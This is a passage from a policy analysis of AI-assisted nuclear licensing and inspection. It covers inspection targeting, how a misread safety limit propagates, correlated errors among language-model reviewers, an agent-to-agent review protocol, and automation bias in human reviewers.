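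Dividing by inspections instead of sites corrects the ranking in this example, but the resulting rate can still mislead when a group has had few inspections. Ten inspections at a 10 percent violation rate have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no violations. Group B would then have a recorded rate of zero, and a regulator that trusted this figure might stop inspecting it.

Inspectors don't choose sites at random. If they visit the sites that worry them most, the violation rate they find will overstate the rate at the sites they didn't visit. A model can adjust for reasons recorded in the data, such as past findings, but not for a hunch that nobody wrote down.

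Resident inspectors and a baseline inspection program give nuclear power plants some protection against this loop, but it can still affect how closely inspectors look at each plant. The NRC has told inspectors to use the minimum number of samples at plants in the best performance category when no samples particularly important to risk are available. Fewer samples will usually produce fewer findings, which helps a plant stay in that category. The policy may well be reasonable for plants with long records of good performance, but a model trained on the number of findings would treat part of the effect of reduced inspection as an improvement in safety.

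These differences could grow. The NRC reduced the expected resources for baseline inspections by about 12 percent from 2020 to 2024 and planned a further cut of about 30 percent. Together, the cuts would leave about 62 percent of the 2020 level.

Analysts can weaken the loop by predicting outcomes that the regulator learns about without an inspection, such as injuries or equipment failures that companies must report. The best study of workplace safety inspections used such outcomes.

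### Evidence from workplaces, restaurants and water pollution

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program that had chosen some inspections at random. This let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that inspectors had not visited. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction.

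They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting other workplaces. Choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have prevented more than twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, and that prediction is much simpler to make. This is strong evidence that better targeting can prevent harm, but the gain is an estimate from past data, since OSHA did not use the new lists.

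In water pollution, the possible gains look larger but the evidence is weaker. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which US facilities would fail an inspection. Inspecting the facilities most likely to fail could detect more than seven times as many violations as existing practice. Giving every facility a minimum chance of inspection and accounting for each state's inspection budget reduced the estimate to about twice as many. The lower estimate is the better guide for a real agency. Both estimates depend on predictions for facilities that inspectors had not visited, so nobody knows how many of the extra violations were real.

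Research on restaurant inspections began earlier, and later studies have qualified some of the first results. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues used online reviews to separate Seattle restaurants with severe hygiene violations from those with none, and were right more than 82 percent of the time. Altenburger and Ho repeated the analysis in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019). The original test, they found, had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with extremely good or bad results. On the full set, adding reviews to the city's past inspection records did not significantly improve predictions.

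In 2014, Chicago tested a model that scored restaurants to set the order of inspections. Inspectors worked in their usual order for two months while analysts calculated the order that the model would have chosen. The city reported that inspectors would have found critical violations about a week earlier on average if they had followed the model's order. It did not measure whether fewer people became ill.

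Singh, Shah and colleagues later examined the Chicago model in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2022) and found that it treated inspections differently depending on which inspector had carried them out, so neighborhoods benefited unequally. This is another form of the data problem, because if one inspector records more violations than another in the same kind of kitchen, a model can rate a restaurant as riskier just because its inspector was stricter.

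Nuclear regulators can learn from the methods of these studies, but they won't see gains of the same size. There are many restaurants and workplaces, and many of them have violations, but the United States has fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, and serious findings are rare. The studies are more relevant to the hospitals, industrial firms and other users of radioactive material that the NRC also inspects, because there are many more of them than reactors.

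### Random inspections and minimum coverage

The simplest protection against the feedback loop is to choose some sites at random. Each site then has a known chance of a visit, whatever its score, and the regulator learns how common violations are at lower-ranked sites.

A small random sample of inspections takes years to become informative. Twelve random inspections a year at a 10 percent violation rate find 1.2 violations on average, and in 28 percent of years (0.9¹²) they find none. Suppose that in the first year they find one, while 48 inspections chosen by score find 12, a rate of 25 percent. These results do not establish that the score does better than random selection, because one violation in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 38 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which includes 25 percent.

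The regulator therefore has to pool results over several years. After five years at the same rates, it would have six violations from 60 random inspections, which narrows the range to about 4 to 21 percent. The 240 targeted inspections would have found 60 violations. This would be good evidence that inspections targeted by the score find more violations than random ones, provided that the rules and inspection methods stayed much the same.

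If targeted inspections find a violation 25 percent of the time and random ones 10 percent, a regulator that replaces 12 targeted inspections a year with random ones will find about 1.8 fewer violations. That loss seems acceptable, because without random inspections the regulator couldn't tell whether the targeting score was useful.

Random choice doesn't guarantee that every site gets a visit. With 12 random inspections a year among 200 sites, a particular site has a 27 percent chance of at least one in five years. A regulator that can't accept longer gaps needs a minimum frequency, such as one visit to each site every five years. For 200 sites, this takes 40 of the 60 yearly inspections and leaves 20 for targeting and random checks. Visiting each site every ten years takes 20 inspections a year, but a dangerous site could then go a decade without one.

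A field experiment in India suggests that required inspections may do little to reduce pollution. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with a state environmental regulator that raised inspections to the prescribed minimum at a random set of industrial plants. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but the regulator did not find a larger number of extreme polluters among them, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. Inspectors already seemed to know which plants polluted most. Minimum coverage is still useful where inspectors lack that knowledge, for example at new sites or after experienced staff leave.

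### Overrides and gaming

Inspectors also know things that aren't in the data. For example, an inspector who hears that a plant's maintenance chief has just resigned may reasonably want to go there before a site with a higher score. A regulator can allow this but require a written reason.

The evidence on such overrides is mixed. The Indian experiment supports leaving inspectors some freedom, but *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, reports the opposite from a pilot with restaurant inspectors. Two algorithms, one simple and one more complex, predicted violations better than the department's existing approach. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly for other organizational reasons, and their decisions did not improve.

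A regulator should therefore find out whether its inspectors' overrides help. It can record the site the inspector chose, the site it replaced and the inspector's reason, then inspect both sites in a random sample of cases. If the chosen sites have more violations, the inspectors' reasons may suggest new inputs for the score. The extra visits and written reasons take time, and inspectors will stop writing useful reasons if nobody reads them.

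Companies may also learn to lower their scores without becoming safer. Under the formula above, if the site with a 31 percent predicted chance of a violation did not report its two events, its *z* would fall from −0.8 to −1.4 and its predicted chance to 20 percent. Using a language model to read a site's own reports creates a similar incentive to describe failures in reassuring words.

A regulator can make risk scores harder to manipulate by keeping the exact weights confidential, but this also makes it harder for companies to challenge a wrong score. Publishing the factors but not the weights is a reasonable compromise. Inspectors on random visits can compare a site's event reports with its maintenance records. The penalty for hiding an event should be much larger than the effect of reporting it.

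These checks will become more important at the NRC, which plans to revise its performance indicators to use data the industry already collects, and then to reduce inspection in most of the areas the indicators cover. The new indicators may well detect some problems earlier than occasional visits would. But the companies supply the data, and with fewer inspections the NRC will have fewer chances to notice errors in it.

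## How an error reaches a licensing decision

When the Department of Energy tested Gordian on a license chapter, the tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. An error like this can pass through several documents and reviewers before it affects a plant. The example below traces such an error from an AI summary to an inspection plan. The plant and its figures are invented.

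### One wrong limit, from summary to inspection

A gas-cooled reactor heats helium in its core. After the helium gives up its heat, a circulator (a large fan) blows it back into the steel reactor vessel at about 260 °C. The vessel chapter of the application shows that the steel stays strong enough up to 370 °C, so this is the safety limit for the returning gas. The circulator chapter gives an operating range of 200 to 400 °C, which is also correct because the fan tolerates more heat than the vessel.

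Mistakenly recording an operating range as a safety limit usually makes a license too strict, but here it makes the license too lax because the range belongs to a machine that can run hotter than the vessel.

The error starts when an AI tool summarizes the plant's main limits for the project manager. It gives 400 °C as the safety limit for the returning helium and cites the circulator chapter. The manager could see from the cited page that the number belongs to an operating range but, with 150 other values to check, may stop after finding the number there.

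The tool then cross-checks the summary against the chapters and should flag the mismatch between 400 and 370. However, the vessel chapter calls the quantity "vessel inlet temperature" and the circulator chapter calls it "helium return temperature", so the tool treats them as different parameters. A reviewer who reads the full list could notice the conflict, but only if they know that both names refer to the temperature of the same gas.

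A language model drafts the safety evaluation from the summary and writes that the staff find the 400 °C limit acceptable. The reviewer should look for the staff work behind this sentence. A specialist has checked the vessel at 370 °C and found it sound, and a reviewer in a hurry may accept that work as support without comparing the two temperatures.

The limit then becomes a license condition. The applicant's engineers know the vessel and could correct the draft condition, but companies have more reason to object to a limit that is too strict than to one that is too lenient. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards might also ask about the vessel, but its reviews now concentrate on novel issues, and the NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

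Finally, a tool uses the license to prepare an inspection plan, under which the inspector must confirm that the reactor shuts down automatically before the helium reaches 400 °C. The inspector finds the shutdown set at 390 °C and records no violation. The inspector would discover the problem by reading the vessel analysis, but the task is to compare the plant with its license. If a fault later raises the helium to 385 °C, the reactor will keep running with its vessel hotter than the analysis allows.

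From the safety evaluation on, each document is consistent with the one before it, so even a careful reviewer can't find the error by comparing only neighboring documents. To find it, someone has to go back and check the vessel chapter.

### Why successive checks are not independent

If the five checks were independent and each caught 80 percent of errors, about one error in 3,000 (0.2⁵) would get through. But if four of the five people compare their document only with the previous one, the fifth is the only real check on this kind of error, and one in five gets through.

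Trust in a tool can also weaken the human check that follows it. Suppose an application has 10 serious defects. The tool finds *T* of them, the reviewer confirms those and then finds a share *r* of the rest. The number left is:

(10 − *T*) × (1 − *r*)

The table uses invented figures.

| Who checks | Found by the tool | Share of the rest found by the reviewer | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0 | 80% | 2 |
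| Tool and attentive reviewer | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Tool and trusting reviewer | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Better tool and trusting reviewer | 9 | 20% | 0.8 |

In the third row, the tool finds half the defects, yet twice as many remain in the application as if the reviewer had worked alone. If the reviewer finds less than 60 percent of the defects the tool missed, the regulator would have done better without the tool.

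The last row shows that a good enough tool helps even an inattentive reviewer. If the reviewer finds only 20 percent of the defects the tool misses, the tool has to find at least eight of the ten for the two together to beat an attentive reviewer working alone. A weaker tool can also help if the reviewer was already inattentive without it. A reviewer who finds only 20 percent unaided misses eight defects, and the tool that finds five reduces this to four.

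Even an attentive reviewer may miss the same defects as the tool, because some are hard for both to find. Suppose five of the ten defects are easy, such as a wrong unit, and five are hard, such as an accident that nobody analyzed. An attentive reviewer working alone finds all the easy ones and three of the hard ones, or 80 percent of the total. If the tool finds only the five easy ones, the reviewer still misses two defects when using it. A regulator that tests the tool and the reviewer separately, then multiplies their miss rates (50 and 20 percent), would wrongly expect only one missed defect. It should test them together and count the defects that both miss.

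### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

A regulator could have a second language model check the first model's work. This helps less the more often both models are wrong about the same thing, and recent research suggests that this happens far more often than chance would predict.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one standard test. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

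To see what this means for a second check, take two models that are each wrong 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 percent of items. With a correlation of 0.56, the share is:

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

The second model would then catch about 40 percent of the first one's errors, instead of 92 percent.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent models would give as much statistical information as *n* models with an average error correlation *ρ*:

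*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, are equivalent to about 3.5. The leading and smaller models shared few errors (correlation 0.07), so mixing them added information. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three leading models.

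Older models showed the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it also accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

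The result closest to regulatory work comes from law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because it included some weak models. Majority voting also fell short in programming tests, where *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that it gave less than half the gain in reliability expected from independent programs.

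*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This result is weaker evidence about document review, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. Human forecasters also share some errors for this reason, although the correlations between their errors are typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

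*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether other AI systems' work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on programming tasks. Some models were consistently stricter than others, which may explain the difference from the other studies. These figures alone don't establish that the errors were independent, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often the models are wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors, two independent models that are each wrong 28 percent of the time would overlap by about 16 percent. If each were wrong only 10 percent of the time, they would overlap by about 5 percent, so 16 percent would still be a lot.

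*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to an acceptance test with seeded defects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. Two separate reviews by the same model found a combined 64 errors, or 42.7 percent. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85, or 56.7 percent, and both models missed the other 65. If each model's misses had been independent of the other's, the two would have found about 96 errors.

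Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The evidence is also weaker because software matched the findings to the planted errors, nobody checked the matches by hand, and Song could not verify the original output of the same-model reviews. A regulator can still reasonably expect some benefit from a second model, but shouldn't count it as a second independent reviewer.

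### When applicant and regulator both use AI

The same problem arises when an applicant drafts with one model and the regulator reviews with another. If both models misread a type of table in the same way, the regulator's tool will miss the applicant's mistake. The two tools may also search the same documents. Nuclear News reported that Gordian had access to the NRC's archive in the Energy Department's test. An error in an archived document can therefore affect both the application and the review.

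Applicants can also check their drafts with a tool like the regulator's before they file, which helps by removing defects early. Suppose a draft has 10 defects, and the applicant's engineers correct the five that their tool finds. If the regulator uses the same tool, it will find few or none of the other five. The application is better, but the regulator's tool has added almost nothing, and the reviewer may read less closely because its report is clean.

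If a regulator's tool found half of the seeded defects in an acceptance test, the regulator would expect it to find about half of the real defects in an application. That estimate will be too high if the applicant has already used its own tools to remove the kinds of defect the regulator's tool can find. The regulator should ask applicants which tools they used, and its own tests should include some defects that those tools missed.

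### Argonne's proposal for agent-to-agent exchanges

Researchers at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories want to connect the two sides' tools directly. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, propose the Regulatory Context Protocol, a set of rules for messages between an applicant's AI agents and a regulator's. An exchange would go as follows:

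1. Each agent publishes a record of which side it works for, which applications it may handle and what it may do. The agents read each other's records before they start.
2. The applicant's agent submits the application, and the regulator's agent returns a receipt.
3. The regulator's agent asks for a piece of information, such as a design value. The applicant's agent searches the company's private files and replies. A shared host stores both messages under the application's official docket number.
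4. The regulator's agent can ask follow-up questions. If the answers are sufficient, it closes the matter without a formal request.
5. If the answers reveal a real gap, the agent drafts a request for additional information. It can't send this until an NRC reviewer has approved and electronically signed it.
6. The applicant's engineers do the necessary work and reply formally.

The proposal has four safeguards. First, each side controls what leaves its private files, and every message carries a label such as public or proprietary. Second, every message goes into a permanent record, with a signature and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. Third, agents must support each binding statement with a chain of citations, and a person has to write any statement that lacks one. Fourth, staff can watch an exchange and intervene at any time, and only a person can sign a legally binding act.

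These safeguards would make it much easier to trace who wrote each statement and which source it came from. They are weaker against an error like the 400 °C limit, which has a real citation. As Dave and colleagues write, "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination." None of the four safeguards requires the two sides to use different models. Nobody has to approve the routine exchanges in steps 3 and 4 either, although a reviewer might later rely on them.

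The team tried the protocol in a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system at Argonne. The regulator's agent asked for the fault detector's settings, and the applicant's agent replied that the detector had a 1 percent false alarm rate, a 100-second window and fewer than one false alarm a day. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because a day has 864 such windows, and if each counts as one test, a 1 percent rate gives about nine false alarms a day. The software may combine windows in a way that explains the difference, but the regulator's agent closed the matter without raising it, after asking how quickly the software would detect faults and whether the company had validated the settings.

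In a second exchange, the regulator's agent asked how the company had validated the software's models. The applicant's agent said that formal test reports were incomplete and that the preliminary results had not received an independent quality review. After two rounds of questions, the regulator's agent correctly drafted a formal request. A human reviewer who saw this would probably want to reopen the first exchange too, because the regulator's agent had accepted validation results in that exchange without opening the report.

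### Where the 65 and 77 percent come from

Dave and colleagues used a model to project that the protocol would cut review time by 65 percent and labor costs by 50 to 77 percent. They observed its speed only in the mock review, where the two rounds of questions about the detector took less than two minutes.

The cost model starts with 4,000 formal questions, roughly the number in the first NuScale review. At an assumed average of 89 hours per question and $250 an hour, the work costs $89 million. The team then estimated how much of this work agents could do. In the middle scenario, agents replace 95 percent of the labor on routine questions, 72 percent on complex ones and 55 percent on novel ones, which reduces the cost to $28 million. The 77 percent saving comes from the most optimistic scenario. In support, the team cites experiments in which AI made consultants 25 percent faster and programmers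 55.8 percent faster, but both results are well below 77 percent and neither concerned licensing.

The time model predicts that a 42-month review would take 15 months with connected AI agents, or 21 months if each side used AI separately and kept the present formal exchanges. Connecting the agents therefore accounts for only about six of the 27 months saved. Most of those six months depend on the assumption that routing a novel question between the two organizations would take five days instead of 30. The 42-month baseline is also out of date. The NRC reviewed NuScale's later US460 design in 22 months, so the saving compared with current practice would probably be smaller.

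The comparison in Dave's May 2026 slides is more misleading. The slides compare the projected $28 million and 15 months with NuScale's actual $500 million and seven years, but the $28 million covers only asking and answering formal questions, while the $500 million covers NuScale's whole application.

The model also has no term for errors that people miss when they review the agents' work, or for reopening a decision later, although it includes the hours they spend on review. A regulator could get better evidence by running the agents alongside an ordinary review and comparing their questions, answers and errors with those of the staff.

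### How an error becomes a precedent

Once the NRC publishes the safety evaluation with the 400 °C limit, tools used on later applications can retrieve it as a precedent. Suppose a second company applies to build a reactor with the same type of vessel. Its drafting tool searches the archive for a limit on returning helium and finds the evaluation, which answers the question more directly than the original vessel chapter. The new application gives 400 °C and cites the NRC. The regulator's tool finds the same evaluation and reports that the proposed limit agrees with an earlier decision.

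If the NRC approves the second plant, the next search will return two decisions that support 400 °C, and after another approval it will return three. All of them come from one misread number, though they look like separate evidence. A reviewer may also be less willing to doubt a finding that a colleague has signed than an AI summary.

Someone who worked on the first review and is still at the NRC might remember the correct limit. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop.

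Companies are likely to reuse earlier analyses more often. Under a rule the NRC finalized in autumn 2026, they can support commercial applications with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors in Energy and Defense Department programs. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The NRC has promised to keep reviewing each project independently. Some commenters who opposed the rule feared it would bypass independent oversight.

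Reusing earlier work saves time when that work is sound. The required comparison should catch a limit that fits the demonstration reactor but not the commercial plant. It won't catch an error that appears in both sets of documents. If both list the same wrong limit of 400 °C, for example, the comparison will show no difference. To find that error, the reviewer has to trace the limit back to the original analysis.

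### Look-back reviews

When a regulator discovers that a tool has produced a serious error, it has to find out which decisions the error affected. Suppose an engineer at the first plant notices that the license allows hotter helium than the vessel analysis does. The regulator should act before completing a full investigation. It can confirm the 370 °C limit in the vessel chapter within a day and have the plant lower its automatic shutdown setting.

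Staff next have to find every decision that used the faulty output. They first work out which versions of the tool make the mistake by giving each version the same chapters again. If the regulator keeps decision logs, staff can use them to find the reviews that used those versions. But the logs won't show where somebody copied the number by hand, so staff also have to find later documents that cite the faulty evaluation and search for the wrong value under each name the industry uses for it. The permanent, linked record that Dave and colleagues propose would make this search easier.

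Staff then rank the decisions by safety significance. Decisions about operating plants come before those about unbuilt ones, and a limit that protects the reactor vessel comes before one that protects a replaceable pump. A limit set 30 degrees too high is also more urgent than one set two degrees too high, unless the plant with the smaller error runs very close to its limit.

If the search finds 400 decisions and 20 of them could affect an important barrier, staff should redo the analysis for all 20. The new reviewers should start from the original application, without the AI output or the old finding, since either could lead them to the same answer. Sometimes they will find that the decision was right even though a reason for it was wrong. For example, a plant whose helium can't physically exceed 300 °C is safe under either limit, but its license still needs correcting.

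For the other 380 decisions, staff could start by redoing a random sample of, say, 30. If they find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 34 of the 380 are wrong. Whether that many errors would be acceptable depends on what the decisions concern. If the sample turns up a serious error, staff should redo all 380.

Besides amending the license, the regulator should publish a corrected safety evaluation, tell every applicant and licensee that relied on the old one, and change any inspection plans that contain the wrong limit. The old evaluation has to stay in the archive, but staff should mark it as corrected and remove it from the tool's ordinary search index, or the tool may retrieve the 400 °C limit again. They can also add the original chapters to the acceptance test to check whether the next version of the tool reads the table correctly.

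## Human review that can catch the tool's errors

Everyone who handled the wrong helium limit could have noticed that 400 °C applied to a fan, not the reactor vessel. But each had a plausible document from the previous step and little reason to question it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. A regulator that relies on human review to catch a tool's errors therefore has to design the review so that people still check.

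### Two mistakes people make with automated tools

A reviewer can overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose a tool lists six gaps in a chapter on fire protection but misses that the applicant never analyzed a fire in the cable room. Without the tool, the reviewer might have asked about cables, but with six gaps to follow up, they may assume that the list is complete.

A reviewer may also accept something the tool got wrong despite having good reason to doubt it. If the tool gives a pump's flow rate as 40 liters a second and the reviewer's rough calculation gives 34, the reviewer may assume the calculation is wrong and accept the tool's figure. Somebody can check a wrong statement against the source, but to find a problem the tool left out, the reviewer has to read the application as if there were no tool.

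*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies decades of research on these mistakes to nuclear licensing. Adam Stein, director of nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, wants regulators to use AI, but with controls on how people rely on it.

In a 1998 cockpit simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots followed wrong automated recommendations even when these contradicted other evidence and their own earlier assessment. In the same research program, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false alert did so in the simulator. NRC reviewers who sincerely intend to check every output could likewise accept a wrong one.

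### Experiments on clinicians

Most of the controlled research is medical. Stein takes his main figures from a randomized experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed hospital patients from case descriptions, with help from an accurate AI model or a systematically biased one. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the baseline.

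| AI help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 to +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanations | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanations | −9.1 |

Clinicians did worse with the biased model than with no AI. Explanations gave no significant protection, since the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Stein concludes that current forms of explanation are not a reliable safeguard, though one experiment can't rule out that a better kind would help. He also writes that the loss was more than three times the gain, which is true of the smaller gain (11.3 / 2.9 ≈ 3.9) but not of the larger one (11.3 / 4.4 ≈ 2.6).

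A tool can do this kind of harm and still improve the average. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the tool misleads people, and suppose that it otherwise helps as much as the accurate model did. Using the smaller gain, the average change in accuracy is:

(1 − *q*) × 2.9 − *q* × 11.3

This is positive as long as *q* is below about 20 percent. A tool that misleads people in 5 percent of cases would raise average accuracy by about 2.2 points. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but a safety regulator has to ask which cases make up the 5 percent, because one of them could involve the limit that protects the reactor vessel.

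Older experiments had similar results. When Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave doctors in training deliberately wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent. In several other controlled studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a tool in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Experts were generally less vulnerable than novices but still made both kinds of mistake.

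None of those studies used a modern language model. Goh and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which doctors judged cases of chest pain with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. These gains are much larger than those in the 2023 experiment, but the averages do not show how often doctors abandoned a correct answer because of GPT-4. Stein cites no experiment from 2026 on professionals using language models, and GPT-4 is several generations behind the models that regulators can now use.

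The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to licensing. The clinicians gave one answer to each short case, while a reviewer may have months, can question the applicant and must write down reasons. However, reviewers have the disadvantage of getting little feedback on what they missed. A wrong limit in a license can go unnoticed for years, while a doctor may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong. The experiments give a regulator good reason to expect some automation bias in its own staff, but the regulator would have to measure how much.

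### What changes when the work is slow

Most experiments on automation bias last an hour or two. Stein is more worried about what happens over months and years of document review, starting with habituation, in which people check less because checking has rarely found errors. Suppose 99 percent of a tool's statements are correct. A new user who carefully checks 50 of them has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no errors, and may decide that further checking is a waste of time. This happens sooner with a more accurate tool, whereas users of a tool that was often wrong would stay alert or stop using it.

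Reviewers can also lose skill. If a tool does the routine comparisons and completeness checks, staff get less practice at them and may no longer be able to tell when the tool has done them badly. The agency may not notice, because applications keep moving through at the same pace. New employees who start with the tool may never learn to work without it.

Finally, responsibility can spread so thinly that nobody checks. The specialist may assume that the project manager verified the summary, while the manager assumes that the specialist will catch technical errors. Stein uses the US Patriot missile system to illustrate how an organization can create this problem. In 2003, Patriot operators fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classed as threats, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and organizational culture, which had not stressed independent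 verification, and less on the individual crews. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also studied air defense incidents, along with accidents involving Tesla, Boeing and Airbus. They recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and organizational processes.

Slow review also has advantages, as Stein acknowledges. Reviewers have time to think, several people look at important findings, and written reasons give others something to challenge. But these reasons help much less if the reviewer has copied them from the tool.

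Stein acknowledges that regulators have barely begun to use these tools and that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review. This is the weakest part of his case, which is a prediction from other fields. The prediction also can't be tested quickly. Stein suggests that how well people check a tool's work in its first months may be a poor guide to how well they check it two years later, and SimplifAI is not yet two years old. The NRC could start measuring the quality of its reviewers' checking now, while many of them still remember how they worked before.

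In its guidance on control rooms, NUREG-0711, the NRC already has applicants justify which tasks they give to automation and show that operators can take over if it fails. Stein proposes that the NRC apply the same approach to its own reviews.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

In one practice, the reviewer writes a provisional finding, with reasons, before opening the AI output. In the helium example, the specialist would read the vessel chapter and write down 370 °C before seeing the tool's figure of 400 °C, which would make the conflict hard to miss.

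The clinical research suggests that this isn't enough by itself, because the clinicians who changed a right answer to a wrong one had formed their own judgment first. A written record at least makes the change visible. If the procedure also requires a reason for every change, the specialist has to explain why 400 is right, which means going back to the page that figure came from.

The practice uses up much of the time the tool could save, because the reviewer still does the analysis. Stein would therefore require it only for findings with serious consequences. If 30 of the 300 findings in a review fall into that group and each provisional finding takes four hours, the practice adds at most 120 hours, and less if the reviewer would have done some of the analysis anyway.

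### A second reviewer who works separately

A regulator can also have a second qualified person check an important finding. This person should not see the AI output or the first reviewer's conclusion until they have reached their own. Otherwise the second check depends on the first, as it did in the helium example.

Some evidence supports having reviewers work separately. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, so two reviewers who read the same AI summary together may do no better than one. The experiment did not test two people working apart, so it does not show how much separate reviews would help.

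This practice takes more staff time than the others, because it can double the specialist hours spent on each finding it covers. It also needs two people who understand the subject, and a regulator may have only one expert on, say, sodium fires.

The NRC is narrowing one of its independent reviews. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule published on 17 November 2026 that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews the NRC believes the law requires. The NRC will no longer have to send license renewals to the committee, and the rule drops language that allowed the agency to send license amendments. Those amendments include power uprates, the reviews in which staff are testing SimplifAI's technical prompts. The Commission can still ask the committee to look at a particular case. The rule takes effect on 1 February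 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". That may be a sensible use of a small committee, but an AI error is at least as likely in a routine amendment as in a novel design, and reviewers may be less alert to errors in routine amendments.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

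The regulator can test its reviewers with seeded defects, the same method used to test the tool in an acceptance test. A coordinator changes a few statements in an AI summary before the reviewer gets it, for example by replacing 370 with 400. To test whether the reviewer catches omissions, the coordinator deletes a real problem from the tool's list of gaps and checks whether the reviewer raises it. The coordinator records every change and reverses it before anyone signs the safety evaluation.

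Planted errors help counter habituation by teaching reviewers that there is usually something to find. In aviation, exposing pilots to real automation failures during training reduces over-reliance more than warnings do, but does not eliminate it. Planted errors also let a regulator measure what it most needs to know, the share of the tool's mistakes that its reviewers catch. In the earlier example, where the tool found half the defects, the regulator was better off without the tool if reviewers caught less than 60 percent of the defects it missed.

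Small samples make it hard to judge individual reviewers. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent. If a branch finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. The results are therefore more useful for judging a procedure than for ranking staff, and reviewers are more likely to accept the tests if managers use them that way.

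The main danger is that a coordinator forgets to reverse a change and a false limit ends up in a license. Using copies of completed reviews avoids this, but reviewers may recognize them and try harder than usual, and the hours they spend do not advance any current application.

Stein also suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the tool's output, which takes little effort because software can count the edits. If reviewers changed 20 percent of the AI text in the first year and 8 percent in the second, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planted errors can help show which happened. If reviewers still find 80 percent of them, the tool has probably improved. A drop to 50 percent would suggest that reviewers are checking less carefully.

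### Reviewing without the tool

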